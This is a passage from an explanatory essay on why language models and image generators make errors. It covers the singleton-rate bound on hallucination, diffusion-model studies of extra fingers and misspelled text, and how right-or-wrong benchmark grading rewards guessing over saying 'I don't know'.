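A model with a large δ can avoid the bound and still be inaccurate. If the model in the birthday example always answers "1 January" and is always wrong, δ is 1 and the bound falls to zero. A model that always answers "I don't know" also has a large δ if the training data normally give a date, but it makes no errors. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the claim that hallucination is inevitable. A database of questions and answers plus a calculator, with "I don't know" for everything else, wouldn't hallucinate. Training after the first stage can make a chatbot more likely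 to say "I don't know" when it lacks an answer, although most tests reward guessing.

The bound is close to circular because it uses the model's own probabilities to classify outputs as valid or erroneous. Saying that a model generates errors because its probabilities fail to separate valid outputs from errors explains little. The bound helps explain errors when something other than the model's own output, such as a lack of any information about the answer, shows that err_iiv must be high.

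### Facts that occur exactly once

Kalai and colleagues call a fact arbitrary when no pattern predicts it. In their model, each prompt has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of the answers to other prompts. Birthdays nearly fit this model, since knowing other people's birthdays doesn't help predict the next person's.

A method that Alan Turing found, and that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, can estimate from the sample alone how often someone will ask about a birthday the model never saw. An example removed from the sample would be new to someone who had seen all the rest only if it occurred exactly once. So the share of examples that occur once estimates the probability that the next example will be new, which statisticians call the missing mass. The estimate is very good for large samples. With 100 million examples, the guarantee that Kalai and colleagues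 use puts the estimate within about 0.0006 of the true value with 99% probability.

Their version of this estimate is the singleton rate, the number of facts that occur exactly once divided by the number of training examples, including repeats. If a corpus gives Einstein's birthday four times and a retired baker's once, the singleton rate is one in five, even though half of the distinct birthday facts are singletons.

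To get from missing mass to errors, they use the fact that training can't depend on a date the model never saw. One can therefore imagine someone choosing all the unseen birthdays at random after training has finished. Any rule for telling the valid ones from the errors is then wrong half the time on average, and doubling that gives the missing mass, or approximately the singleton rate. Theorem 2 adds the corrections. With at least 99% probability,

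err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where sr is the singleton rate, min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any prompt and N is the number of training examples.

Suppose the singleton rate for birthdays is 0.20 and N is 100 million. Each prompt has 364 wrong dates. It has two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", so the first correction is 2/364, or 0.0055. The natural logarithm of 100 million is 18.42, so the next one is (35 + 110.5)/10,000, or 0.0146. That leaves

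err ≥ 0.20 − 0.0055 − 0.0146 − δ ≈ 0.180 − δ

A well-calibrated model should therefore give a false birthday at least 18% of the time. This lower bound drops to about 0.077 − δ with a million examples and disappears with ten thousand. Theorem 2 also shows that, with the same 100 million examples, some perfectly calibrated model errs at most about 20.1% of the time, so the lower bound is fairly tight.

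The model behind that upper bound memorizes every birthday it has seen, including those it saw once, and guesses the rest. All its errors are therefore about people missing from the training data, and it makes none about the retired baker. In the theorem, the number of singletons indicates how many other people the sample has missed. The result doesn't show that models forget whatever they see only once, which may well happen but would be a different failure.

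The singleton rate evidently doesn't explain one of the best-known kinds of hallucination, invented references to books and articles, like the precedents in the New York brief. In the *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues expect publications to have a low singleton rate, because authors list their work on web pages and CVs and other people cite it. Chatbots have nevertheless invented many references. This doesn't contradict the lower bound, since the true error rate can be higher. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may be worse than a database at storing titles.

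### What changes when the outputs are pictures

Kalai and colleagues say that their analysis covers density estimation in general, meaning any attempt to learn a probability distribution from examples, and not just next-word prediction. This is true of Corollary 1, which also holds for image generators because its proof doesn't assume that the data are words or that the model was trained in a particular way. But the bound is useless if the terms subtracted from err_iiv are too large, and their size depends on how one counts images.

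Finiteness is the easiest condition to meet. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels, with 256 levels for each of three colours, has a finite number of possible values, 2^1,572,864. Token-based generators choose from a finite set of codes. A diffusion model calculates with continuous values, but software rounds them off at the end. The lower bound doesn't require computing the probability of one exact picture, which may be impractical. The same proof also works with continuous values if volumes replace the counts |V| and |E|, provided the region of errors has a finite volume.

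The ratio |V|/|E| is a bigger problem. A birthday question has one right date, but "a portrait of a woman waving" has an enormous number of valid pictures. If E contains every picture that isn't a decent portrait, nearly all of E looks like television static, and E is so much larger than V that the ratio is practically zero. But the quiz then only requires the generator to tell portraits from static, which any competent one can do, so err_iiv is close to zero too and the bound guarantees nothing.

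We could instead restrict E to portraits that are fine except for the hands. That makes the quiz harder, as it should be, but we no longer know the size of the ratio. It depends on whether there are more ways to draw the picture with a bad hand than with a good one, counted pixel by pixel. If the ratio is near one, the bound is again useless.

The argument for birthdays fits factual errors in images better. For example, a picture of a particular village church could be wrong about any of ten yes-or-no features, such as whether the tower has a clock. For every accurate picture, there are then 1,023 others with the same view, light and weather but at least one feature wrong. The ratio of accurate to inaccurate pictures is about 0.001, smaller than the ratio for birthdays. If the training data contain no evidence about those features, the generator can only guess, and the argument applies with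 little change.

The argument for a small δ carries over directly to image generators that predict codes, because they usually train with the same cross-entropy loss. Diffusion models usually train with a different loss, the average squared error of the noise prediction,

E‖ε − ε_θ(xₜ, t)‖²

where ε is the noise that the training program added. If developers weight the noise levels in a particular way, this loss becomes an upper bound on cross-entropy, up to a constant. They often choose other weights because the pictures look better. Even with the right weights, pushing down an upper bound is not the same as minimizing the thing below it, so the argument from the slope no longer goes through as it stands.

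The score function also makes the argument for small δ harder to apply to diffusion models. That argument relies on multiplying all the probabilities in one region by the same factor s. The score is the gradient of the log probability, and the rescaling adds only a constant, log s, to the log probability, so the score inside the region stays the same. It changes only at the region's border or at high noise levels, where blurred versions of different regions overlap. A diffusion model may still be well calibrated in practice, but measurement would have to show this, because the proof for language models doesn't establish it.

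### When unseen doesn't mean wrong

A more basic problem with applying Theorem 2 to images is that it is about facts that follow no rules, while hands do follow rules. Almost every photograph in a training set occurs once. If we treat whole photographs as facts, the 5,000 hand pictures that Aithal and colleagues used have a singleton rate close to 1, and the theorem would imply that nearly every new hand is an error. That is wrong, because a hand in a new pose can be correct.

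The same difficulty exists in text, wherever people want something new from a model. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, start from an earlier version of the theorem, which Kalai and Vempala published in 2024. It assumed that every statement missing from the training data was equally likely to be true, and that false statements vastly outnumbered true ones. On those assumptions a model has practically no chance of stating an unseen truth. Uzunoglu and colleagues therefore add a frontier of candidates that the training data make plausible without settling them. Each candidate has a probability of being true between α and β, and the ratio of true to false statements that a model draws from the frontier then lies between

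α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β)

If every candidate has an even chance, the model makes one discovery per hallucination, on average.

They tested this by training models to propose chemical formulas with given properties and DNA sequence changes with given effects, while controlling how many facts in the training set occurred once. In both fields and in two families of models, having more facts that occurred once led to more correct new answers. Differences in diversity between the training sets didn't explain the result. So the number of facts that occur once, which predicts hallucinations about birthdays, also predicts correct new answers when the data have some structure to learn.

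Image generation is mostly more like chemistry, where general rules apply, than like birthdays, which have to be learned one by one. Users want new pictures, and anatomy and perspective do much to determine which ones are acceptable. To take an invented figure, if the training data made each new hand 99% likely to be right, the formula would give 99 good hands for every bad one. To explain extra fingers, the theory would need estimates of how much can be learned about hands from the data and how much of that the generator learns, and counting photographs that occur only once provides neither estimate.

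### One bound, several causes

Kalai and colleagues list other reasons, besides arbitrary facts, why a generator might do badly at the quiz. All are familiar from the study of classifiers.

A model can be too weak for a pattern that is present in the data. Let opt(G) be the lowest quiz error that any model in a family G can reach. For questions with exactly one valid answer out of C choices, Theorem 3 gives

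err ≥ 2(1 − 1/C)·opt(G)

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" gives the example of a trigram model, an old type that predicts each word from the previous two. It has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of…" and "He lost it and was completely out of…" with "her mind" or "his mind". Both prompts end in "out of", so the model treats them identically. With two choices and opt(G) equal to one half, it must be wrong at least half the time, even with more data.

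Letter counting is a more recent case. In ten trials, the chatbot DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 when asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and found the one D. Kalai and colleagues note that these models process words as tokens, such as D/EEP/SEE/K, which makes individual letters hard to identify. If the two models had similar training data, as they assume, the error came from the model rather than the data.

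Distribution shift means the prompts differ from the training examples. A model may answer "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?" incorrectly if it has mostly read the version with different weights. Bad data are errors in the training text, which a model may repeat. Some problems, such as decrypting a message without the key, are too hard for any practical computation.

Each of these has a plausible counterpart in images, though the counterparts in this table are illustrations and not findings:

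| Cause | Error in text | Error in an image |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary fact missing from the data | Birthday of an obscure person | Clock on the wrong side of a village church |
| Poor model | Miscounted letters, invented references | Six-fingered hand |
| Distribution shift | Feathers and lead of equal weight | Ordinary round arches when the prompt asks for hexagonal ones |
| Bad data | Repeated misconception | Bridge drawn from wrongly captioned photographs |
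| Intractable computation | Wrong decryption | Picture of the wrongly decrypted message |

No model could have learned a birthday that was missing from its training data. Getting a birthday wrong when it was in the data is the same kind of error as drawing a hand wrong, because in both cases the training data contained the answer. A crude program that draws a hand from left to right, using only the last two fingers as context, would have the trigram model's problem. Its context after three fingers is the same as after five, so it can't determine when to stop. Real image generators can use the whole canvas, so their errors must have a subtler cause.

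The second track that Sora added to the Glenfinnan Viaduct is harder to classify. The number of tracks seems like an arbitrary fact, but the bridge appears in the Harry Potter films and is popular with photographers, so Sora's training data may well have shown its single track many times. If so, the error resembles an invented reference, because the training data contained the correct information and the model didn't retain it.

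So the bound covers both text and images, but it is a rule for counting errors and doesn't show that they share a cause. Another mention of the baker's birthday in the training data would help a text model only with that birthday, while a better image model could learn to draw better hands from the same photographs. Because their remedies differ, the errors have different causes in the sense that matters for fixing them.

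The theorem and the grounding argument agree about a birthday missing from the training data, since the model has no evidence to ground its answer. But the theorem also predicts roughly how many such questions the model will get wrong.

### Avoiding errors by drawing less

A generator can avoid errors by producing only outputs that are certain to be valid. Suppose it is given 12, 24 and 36, which are all multiples of some unknown number, and has to produce more multiples of that number. The number 48 is safe because every multiple of 12 fits any rule that allows the three examples. The number 40 is risky because it fits "multiples of 4" but not "multiples of 12". A generator that produces only multiples of 12 never makes an error, but if the rule is "multiples of 4", it misses most of the valid numbers.

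Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, studied a general form of this game. An opponent picks a language, here an infinite set of strings, from a known list and reveals its strings one at a time. They proved that a generator can always reach a point after which everything new it produces is valid, even if it can never work out which language the opponent chose. However, their generator may produce only a narrow part of the language. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2025), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, examined whether a generator can cover the full language while still producing only valid strings. As Kalai and colleagues summarize this work, for many classes of languages a model that generalizes beyond its training data must either produce invalid outputs or fail to produce some valid ones.

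In the number game, more examples settle the rule, so the game shows the tension but not the impossibility. The proofs also concern infinite sequences of examples and an opponent who may reveal them in any order, so they don't give an error rate for a particular chatbot. But they don't depend on what the strings represent, so they also apply to pictures turned into sequences of codes.

People who work on image generators have long called the failure to cover the valid range "mode collapse". A generator that always puts people's hands in their pockets will never draw a sixth finger, but it also can't draw a pianist playing. Hiding the hands is about as close as a picture comes to "I don't know". A chatbot that has no reliable birth date for someone can leave it out and write the rest of the biography, whereas a generator asked for a pianist at the keyboard has to draw something at the ends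 of the arms.

### Rarity in experiments

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the link between singletons and hallucination by controlling how often each fact occurred. They first trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before, on facts from a film database. Each fact was a row listing an actor, a co-star, a film, its director, its genre and the year. They drew 10,000 rows to train each model and varied how unevenly the rows repeated. As the singleton rate went from 0 to 100%, the share of false rows in the models' output rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50%.

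At a singleton rate of 100%, the theorem implies an error rate of about 100% minus miscalibration, so a measured rate of 50% fits only if miscalibration was large. Miao and Kearns found that miscalibration rose with the singleton rate, but they use the bound as a guide and don't claim to have tested it strictly. Bigram models are also very poor models of six-part facts. They predict the director from the film alone, without using the actor, so they can combine parts of two true rows into a false one. A sample with more singletons contains more distinct rows to combine. Some of the rise in errors may therefore come from the weakness of the model rather than from missing facts.

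They then fine-tuned four older language models, two sizes each of T5 and GPT-2, on invented biographies with singleton rates from 15.5% to 99.8%. Hallucination was again lower where the singleton rate was lower. They also tried to reduce hallucination by deliberately worsening the models' calibration. Two-thirds of the way through training, they began repeating 5% of the examples ten times. For the smaller T5 model, trained on data with a singleton rate of 27.65%, hallucination fell by about 40%, while accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same.

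That result appears to support the δ term, but repeating examples late in training made GPT-2 hallucinate more. Repeating them early reduced GPT-2's hallucination by 8 to 10% and had no lasting effect on T5. This fits the "1 January" example, in which poor calibration allows fewer errors but does not guarantee them. The experiments support the general relation between rare facts and hallucination in small models trained on artificial data. The published paper lists two reviewers, A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of Georgia Tech, whose initials and affiliations match those of Kalai and Vempala.

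With images, the evidence concerns rare concepts more than facts that occur once. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, examined 34 models that connect pictures with text, including image generators, together with five large collections of captioned pictures used for training. They counted how often each concept occurred in the collections and compared this with how well the models handled it. Performance rose in proportion to the logarithm of the frequency:

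performance ≈ a + b·log(frequency)

If going from 100 to 1,000 pictures of a concept raises a model's score by a few points, raising it by the same amount again takes 10,000 pictures. All the models also did poorly on a test set of rare concepts.

These systems date from 2024 or earlier, so we can infer little about current generators from the levels they reached. The shape of the curve is more interesting. In the ideal case behind Theorem 2, one example of a fact is enough, and more examples add nothing. A curve that keeps climbing from 1,000 examples to 10,000 looks more like a model that learns slowly from what it has seen. Unlike a date, though, an object's appearance varies, and one photograph of an unfamiliar instrument doesn't show its back. Text and image models both do worse on rare things here, but that pattern could have more than one cause, since compression would produce it too.

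Rarity also fails to explain why image generators draw hands badly. Hands are among the most common objects in photographs, so if rarity caused the errors, generators should draw hands better than obscure instruments. A defender of the statistical account could reply that particular poses are rare, and that a hand on a trumpet seen from below might occur only once in the training data. Researchers could test this by adapting Miao and Kearns's design. They would train image generators on equal numbers of computer-drawn hands, always with five fingers, vary the share of poses that occur only once, and count the fingers in the output. If extra fingers became more common as that share rose, rarity would explain part of the error, and if not, the explanation would have to come from how the generator draws.

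## Why do image generators draw extra fingers and misspelled words?

Most explanations of extra fingers and misspelled words concern diffusion models and start from the score function, which guides each denoising step. They differ on how the network's estimate of this function goes wrong, and on whether the cause is the network's design, its training or the pictures.

### Samples between clusters

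Aithal and colleagues began with data much simpler than pictures. They trained a diffusion model on 50,000 numbers drawn from three narrow bell curves (Gaussians) centred on 1, 2 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.05, and then used it to generate 100 million more. A small share of these fell in the gaps between the clusters, where there was no training data. The researchers call this mode interpolation, a mode being one of the clusters. The middle of a gap is ten standard deviations from the nearest centre, and a sample of 100 million numbers from the true distribution should contain, on average, fewer than one that lies even six standard deviations out.

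This happens because the true score has a jump. The nearest cluster is at 1 for numbers just below 1.5 and at 2 for numbers just above it, so the score reverses direction there. With no noise left, the true score is about −189 at 1.49 and +189 at 1.51. Neural networks learn smooth functions much more easily than jumps, and this network's estimate changed gradually across the gap. A number in the gap near the end of denoising therefore gets too weak a push towards either cluster and may stay there.

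Aithal and colleagues could test this explanation because they had chosen the three curves themselves and so knew the true score. When they ran the same denoising procedure with the true score in place of the network, no number landed in a gap, so the errors came from what the network had learned rather than from the procedure. More training examples and more denoising steps each made the errors rarer. When they moved the third cluster from 3 to 4, far fewer numbers fell between it and its neighbour.

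In the toy dataset of triangles, squares and pentagons, about 5% of the generated images repeated a shape. Averaging pixels doesn't explain this, because the average of a picture with a white square at the top and one with a white square at the bottom has two grey squares, not two white ones. Aithal and colleagues suggest that the blending happens inside the network. They plotted its internal representations of the images in two dimensions, and images with two squares lay between the cluster with a square at the top and the cluster with a square at the bottom. The plot is suggestive, but the plotting method, t-SNE, can distort distances between clusters, and the control with the true score covered only the bell curves.

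The evidence about hands is weaker still, because nobody knows the true score for photographs of hands, so nobody can repeat the control. The model learned from 5,000 photographs of large, clear hands, taken from a collection in which 190 people opened and closed their fingers against a white background. It still drew some hands with six to eight fingers, which casts doubt on one popular explanation, that generators draw hands badly because most hands in photographs are small or half hidden. Aithal and colleagues argue by analogy that a sixth finger is like a second square, and they describe mode interpolation as a potential explanation for extra fingers.

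### Mosaics of training patches

Kamb and Ganguli (2025), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, start from a puzzle. A generator learns from a finite set of pictures, and a perfect score for that set would never lead to a new one. Write yᵢ for the training images and x for the noisy image at step t. The perfect score is

s(x, t) = Σᵢ wᵢ (√ᾱₜ yᵢ − x) / (1 − ᾱₜ)

where wᵢ is the probability that x started out as training image yᵢ before the noise went in. Each training image pulls x towards a faded copy of itself, with a strength that depends on wᵢ. As x gets closer to one of them, that image's weight rises, which makes its pull stronger and brings x closer again. Eventually one training image has all the weight, and the program outputs a copy of it.

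This is consistent with the bell curve experiment, where the true score gave correct new numbers. Aithal and colleagues used the score of the distribution behind their data, which covers numbers that weren't in the sample, while Kamb and Ganguli's formula is for the sample alone. With photographs, developers have only the sample. A network that did its training task perfectly would therefore copy its training pictures, and all new pictures, good or bad, come from networks that do the task imperfectly.

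Kamb and Ganguli attribute the shortfall to two properties of convolutional networks, which process an image by sliding small filters across it. The first is locality, meaning that the output at each pixel depends only on a neighbourhood around it. The second is translation equivariance, meaning that shifting the input shifts the output in the same way. Because the same filters apply everywhere, the network can't use a pixel's position except near the image's edges.

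They then derived the best score that a network with these limits could learn. It has the same form as the formula above, but with patches instead of whole images. Each pixel moves towards the central pixels of patches from any part of any training image, and the patches that best match the pixel's surroundings get the most weight. The generated image is a mosaic because different parts of it can follow different training images.

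In the simplest example, the training set has two images, one all black and one all white. The perfect score can only reproduce those two. The local version, with patches of three by three pixels, can produce any pattern in which each pixel matches the majority colour of the patch around it. Stripes two pixels wide meet this condition, and so do a huge number of other patterns that look like neither training image.

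Whether a mosaic of this kind looks right depends on the size of the patches. Kamb and Ganguli measured how far from each pixel their trained networks drew information. The distance shrank during denoising, to less than about five pixels in the late stages. A network can therefore turn one part of a picture into a trouser leg late in the process without using any information about how many legs are forming elsewhere. Their networks, trained on small pictures of clothing, did produce trousers with three legs and tops with three arms.

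Their formula produced the same three-legged trousers from the same starting noise, without any training. They measured the match more generally with r², which is 1 when the formula predicts the pixels of the network's output perfectly. Across four sets of small images, the median r² in the abstract is 0.94 to 0.96 for the best network on each set, while the more detailed results for two types of network range from 0.89 to 0.96. They had to fit only the patch size at each stage to the trained networks. This is impressive for a theory of a neural network, and it shows that the two limits are enough to produce wrong numbers of limbs.

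Many image generators also have attention layers, which let every part of an image affect every other part directly. When Kamb and Ganguli compared their formula with such a network on 100 images, the median r² fell to 0.77. A formula based on copying whole training images reached 0.48. In the largest group of outputs, the network produced a recognizable object where their formula produced an incoherent mosaic with a similar layout. Attention therefore seems to provide some of the coordination that local patches can't, and the theory covers only part of what such networks do.

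Even without attention, distant parts of a picture affect each other somewhat, because each denoising step carries information a short way across the canvas and the steps add up. Neogi and Iqbal (2026), in *Information spreading in diffusion models from effective field theory*, modelled this process in convolutional networks trained on a toy dataset and on handwritten digits. They measured how much information one pixel's value gives about another's, and found that it grew as a simple theory of Brownian motion predicts. This may help explain how such networks get the number of limbs right as often as they do.

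The repeated squares in Aithal and colleagues' toy dataset fit this theory as well as they fit mode interpolation. If the top and bottom of the canvas develop separately, each can end up with a square. Researchers could tell the two explanations apart by varying the distance between the shapes while keeping the number of training images the same. Locality predicts more repeats when the shapes are farther apart.

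### Symbols that ignore one another

Misspelled signs typically consist of well-formed letters in a meaningless order. Lu, Wang and colleagues reproduced this fault with two easily checked artificial rules in *Towards Understanding Text Hallucination of Diffusion Models via Local Generation Bias* (2025).

The first was a parity rule. Each training image showed a row of 8 or 16 parentheses, with an even number of each kind. The generator was a UNet, a common type of convolutional network, with attention added. It soon drew clear parentheses, but about half of its rows broke the rule, as if each symbol had been chosen at random. It never did better than chance with 16 symbols, while with 8 it eventually learned to reproduce its training images, though a quarter of its output still broke the rule.

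In the other test, each image had a handwritten digit in each corner, and the top two digits had the same sum as the bottom two, as in 2 + 9 = 7 + 4. There are 670 such combinations. Lu and colleagues kept 200 of them out of the training set, then trained a UNet and a DiT. The DiT is a diffusion model built on the transformer, the type of network behind most language models. About 90% of the DiT's images satisfied the rule, compared with 20.6% of the UNet's. Four digits picked at random would satisfy it 6.7% of the time.

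The DiT scored well by memorizing its training examples rather than learning to add. Fewer than 0.5% of either model's images showed a correct combination that wasn't in the training set. Random digits would produce one of the 200 missing combinations about 2% of the time, so both models did worse than random guessing on new sums.

To find out how far the symbols depended on one another, Lu and colleagues defined a local dependency ratio. Take the region R that one symbol occupies, and let J be the matrix of derivatives that shows how the network's output in R responds to small changes anywhere in the input. If J_R is the part of J that concerns changes inside R itself, then

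LDR = average of ‖J_R‖² / ‖J‖²

A ratio of 1 means that the network uses only the symbol's own region to denoise it. The UNet's ratio stayed above 0.75 throughout training. The DiT's ratio also started high, but it fell between 30,000 and 50,000 training steps, just as the DiT's share of correct sums rose.

Lu and colleagues attribute the high ratios to the data. You can't infer anything about one parenthesis in a row from another, because the rule only shows up in the complete row. Early in training, a network therefore gains nothing by looking at a second symbol. They prove that, for such rules, training drives a simple two-layer network towards a state in which it treats every symbol separately, and that further training can't move a network out of exactly that state.

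They also say the digits are independent in pairs, which is not quite right. Two nines on top require two nines below, so that pair occurs in only 1 of the 670 combinations, whereas independence would give about 4.5. The networks still generated mostly wrong sums at first, even with some clues from pairs of digits, so the bias seems to extend beyond the case the proof covers.

Real spelling gives many more such clues, since a Q in English is nearly always followed by a U. Lu and colleagues also trained models on pictures of 1,000 common English words and 1,000 Chinese characters. The models first drew blurred shapes, then clear letters or character parts in meaningless arrangements, and finally copies of the training images. The local dependency ratio was also high in two large public generators, FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5, when they drew images containing text.

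### Is locality in the network, the training or the data?

Kamb and Ganguli attribute wrong limb counts to the limits of convolutional networks. Lu and colleagues think the cause is training rather than architecture, because they found the same bias in transformers and other networks that can use the whole image at every step.

Some of Kamb and Ganguli's own measurements support Lu and colleagues on this point. One of their two network types could use an area of at most 17 by 17 pixels at each step, and the other could use the entire 32 by 32 image. Late in denoising, both mostly used an area less than about five pixels across, much smaller than their designs allowed.

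Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025) offer a third answer in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, which is that networks learn to work locally because of statistical regularities in the images. This could happen because neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be similar. When only a little noise remains, a pixel's neighbours are the best guide to its value, and using more distant pixels hardly reduces the training loss.

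The data can't be the whole explanation either. In *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, Levine and Weiss (2026) trained variants of one network on the same 1,000 face photographs and started them all from the same noise. They varied the number of pooling layers, which shrink the image inside the network so that each later filter covers more of it. With four layers the network mostly copied its training photographs, with three it drew fairly realistic new faces, and with two the faces were badly distorted. Reducing the number of channels blurred the faces, even though each output pixel could still use the same area of the image. They conclude that neither data nor locality is enough to explain the results, and that a generator works well only when its design suits the images.

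The way noise is added can also affect whether an image is consistent. *Sampling, Diffusions, and Stochastic Localization* (2023) describes a test on artificial images that were either mostly red or mostly blue. A small network that used only nearby pixels failed to keep the colour consistent across the image with the standard way of adding noise, but succeeded with a different one.

These findings conflict less than the papers suggest. A network's design limits how much of the image it can use at each point, and the data and training determine how much it uses within that limit. The effect of weakening locality matters more for the errors than the source of locality. The DiT that used information from beyond each digit began to reproduce its training examples, and so did the face generator that used the largest area of the image. Removing locality prevented many of the errors in these small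 experiments, but the models still didn't learn the rule they had been missing.

### Counting the fingers

In *Counting Hallucinations in Diffusion Models*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured how often an image generator draws the wrong number of things when its training images always show the right number. They collected 5,050 photographs of hands, each showing exactly five fingers, and used them to fine-tune a diffusion model that had already learned to draw faces. One program then discarded generated hands too deformed for a finger count, and another counted the fingertips on the rest. The last column below is calculated from their figures.

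| Denoising method | Wrong finger count | Too deformed to count | Wrong count among countable hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, 25 steps | 12.95% | 18.06% | 15.8% |
| Fast, 100 steps | 14.55% | 10.63% | 16.3% |
| Standard, 1,000 steps | 10.75% | 2.39% | 11.0% |

Fu and colleagues report that going from 25 to 100 steps made miscounting worse. Most of that increase disappears in the last column, because the extra steps also made many hands countable that had been too deformed to count. A fairer reading is that the extra steps made the hands look better without making the number of fingers more accurate. The Fréchet Inception Distance, a standard measure of image quality, closely tracked the share of deformed hands but tracked miscounting poorly.

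If mode interpolation causes these errors, more sampling steps should reduce them, and they did on simpler pictures. On hands, only the standard method with 1,000 steps had a clearly lower error rate, but unlike the fast methods, it also adds fresh noise at every step. These results at best partially support the idea that extra fingers come from the same process as the stray numbers between the bell curves.

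Error rates were lower for simpler objects, at 0.6 to 3.8% for geometric shapes and 5 to 10% for mugs, apples and clocks. Fu and colleagues attribute the difference to the complexity of hands. But complexity may not be the only reason, because each of the simpler sets had 30,000 training images, about six times as many as hands, and the shapes were generated by a different type of model. The true error rate for hands is also somewhat higher than the table shows, because the counting program accepts a hand with two thumbs if it has five fingertips.

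They also found a partial remedy, which was to train the generator to produce a mask, a plain silhouette of the hand, alongside each photograph. With one of the fast methods at 50 steps, wrong finger counts fell from 15.99% to 9.66%. Longer training may explain some of the drop, since the version with masks trained for 120,000 steps and the original for 80,000. When they tried masks with an older public generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5, wrong counts fell from 34% to 28% at 25 steps but rose from 36% to 41% at 100.

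None of these figures describes the generators people use in 2026. The newest system that Fu and colleagues tested was Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a 2024 model, and they found that the number of steps affected it in much the same way as it affected their own models. Newer systems are evidently much better at lettering. Tech Times reported this year that OpenAI's Images 2 can lay out an entire magazine, which suggests that it spells far better than the models Lu and colleagues trained. But a demonstration doesn't show how often the system makes mistakes, and it is little evidence of whether it can draw hands correctly or put the right number of apples in a bowl.

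The reason for the improvement is also unclear. OpenAI's thinking mode may help by settling the wording and layout before drawing starts. OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether Images 2 is autoregressive, but if it is, mode interpolation and the patch theory don't apply to it in their present forms.

### A language model can spell

Misspelling counts against the view that a lack of grounding, or contact with the world, causes both kinds of error. A language model trained only on text has no more grounding than an image generator, and arguably less, since the image generator has learned from photographs of real restaurant signs. Yet the language model almost always spells "restaurant" correctly. If a lack of grounding caused misspelling, the language model should misspell words more often than the image generator does.

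The way each system produces words explains the difference better. A language model outputs tokens in which the letters are already in order, so most of the spelling is done when it picks one. It doesn't need to be able to identify those letters. DeepSeek-V3, for example, miscounted the Ds in its own name. A diffusion model has to form every letter out of pixels, and Lu and colleagues' results suggest that it tends to form each one mostly independently of the others.

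The comparison isn't a controlled experiment, because the two systems also differ in their training data and loss functions. Parity is also hard for neural networks in general, so a language model might fail Lu and colleagues' first test too. A better experiment would train a diffusion model and a token-based image generator on the same pictures of words. If the token-based model spelled much better, the cause would be the method of generation, since both would have learned about the world from the same pictures.

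Defenders of the grounding argument can reply that it was never about spelling, which is a convention about marks on a page. A system could learn to spell "restaurant" without knowing anything about restaurants. This reply is reasonable, but defenders who make it concede that one of the best-known image errors has a different cause, and their argument then depends heavily on errors in drawing hands.

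### Would a system that understood hands miscount fingers?

The defender seems to have a better case with hands. Someone who knows what a hand is, how it grips and why it has a thumb wouldn't draw six fingers by accident, even if the drawing were clumsy in other ways. So the defender replies that a generator that draws six fingers doesn't understand hands.

This is a fair description of the networks in Kamb and Ganguli's theory. Their formula contains patches of training images and rules for matching them, and nothing in it represents a whole pair of trousers or the number of its legs. But the formula lacks a representation of the whole object, not evidence about hands. The masks support this, because the generator miscounted less often with them. Another program made them from the same photographs, so the generator had no additional hands to learn from, and it had no hand of its own to move.

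Saying that a generator miscounts fingers because it doesn't understand hands is circular if those errors are the only evidence for the claim. It needs an independent test of understanding, such as whether the network's internal states track the number of fingers while it draws. A network might track the number and still spoil the drawing in the last few steps, when it works on only a few pixels at a time.

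A correct count proves just as little. The DiT produced correct sums nine times out of ten, but almost none that it hadn't already seen. A generator that always drew five fingers might likewise be repeating a familiar arrangement. A better test would be to request something rare in photographs but easy for anyone who knows how hands work, such as two people's hands with their fingers interlocked, and count the fingers on each hand.

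The reply therefore works best as the claim that these generators lack a world model of the hand, meaning an internal representation that constrains all its parts at once. The locality theory is compatible with that claim and explains how the lack leads to a sixth finger. Neither explains why a generator draws two tracks on the Glenfinnan Viaduct, which has only one. Two parallel tracks running the length of a bridge are well coordinated across the whole picture, and a generator with an excellent model of railways could still draw them if it didn't know this bridge.

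## Why do wrong outputs look as confident as right ones?

In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. All three gave wrong answers, with nothing in the wording to indicate an error. ChatGPT suggested "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude described a closed-end fund that trades on the New York Stock Exchange, and DeepSeek opened with "Of course!" and answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

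One reason is that a model has far more data for learning a style than for learning any particular fact. Thousands of texts show how people explain acronyms, but perhaps only a few explain a particular one. Similarly, every sharp photograph helps an image generator learn sharpness, but only photographs of the Glenfinnan Viaduct show how many tracks it has. A model can therefore write a fluent explanation or produce a sharp image and still get the facts wrong. This doesn't explain why a chatbot that hasn't learned a fact answers at all, since it could write "I don't know".

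### What right-or-wrong grading rewards

In their *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers test models. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, while abstaining earns zero, so guessing has the higher expected score whenever there is any chance of being right. A thousand random guesses at birthdays would earn about 2.7 points on average.

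This kind of grading also favours precise answers. A guess of "30 September" can earn the point, but "sometime in autumn" can't, even if it is true.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that only one, WildBench, gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that credit was small. On WildBench's ten-point scale, an unhelpful reply gets 3 or 4, while a fair reply with some factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6, so "I don't know" may score lower than a partly invented answer.

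They propose choosing a threshold t, stating it in the question, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. A correct answer still earns one point and an abstention still earns zero. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

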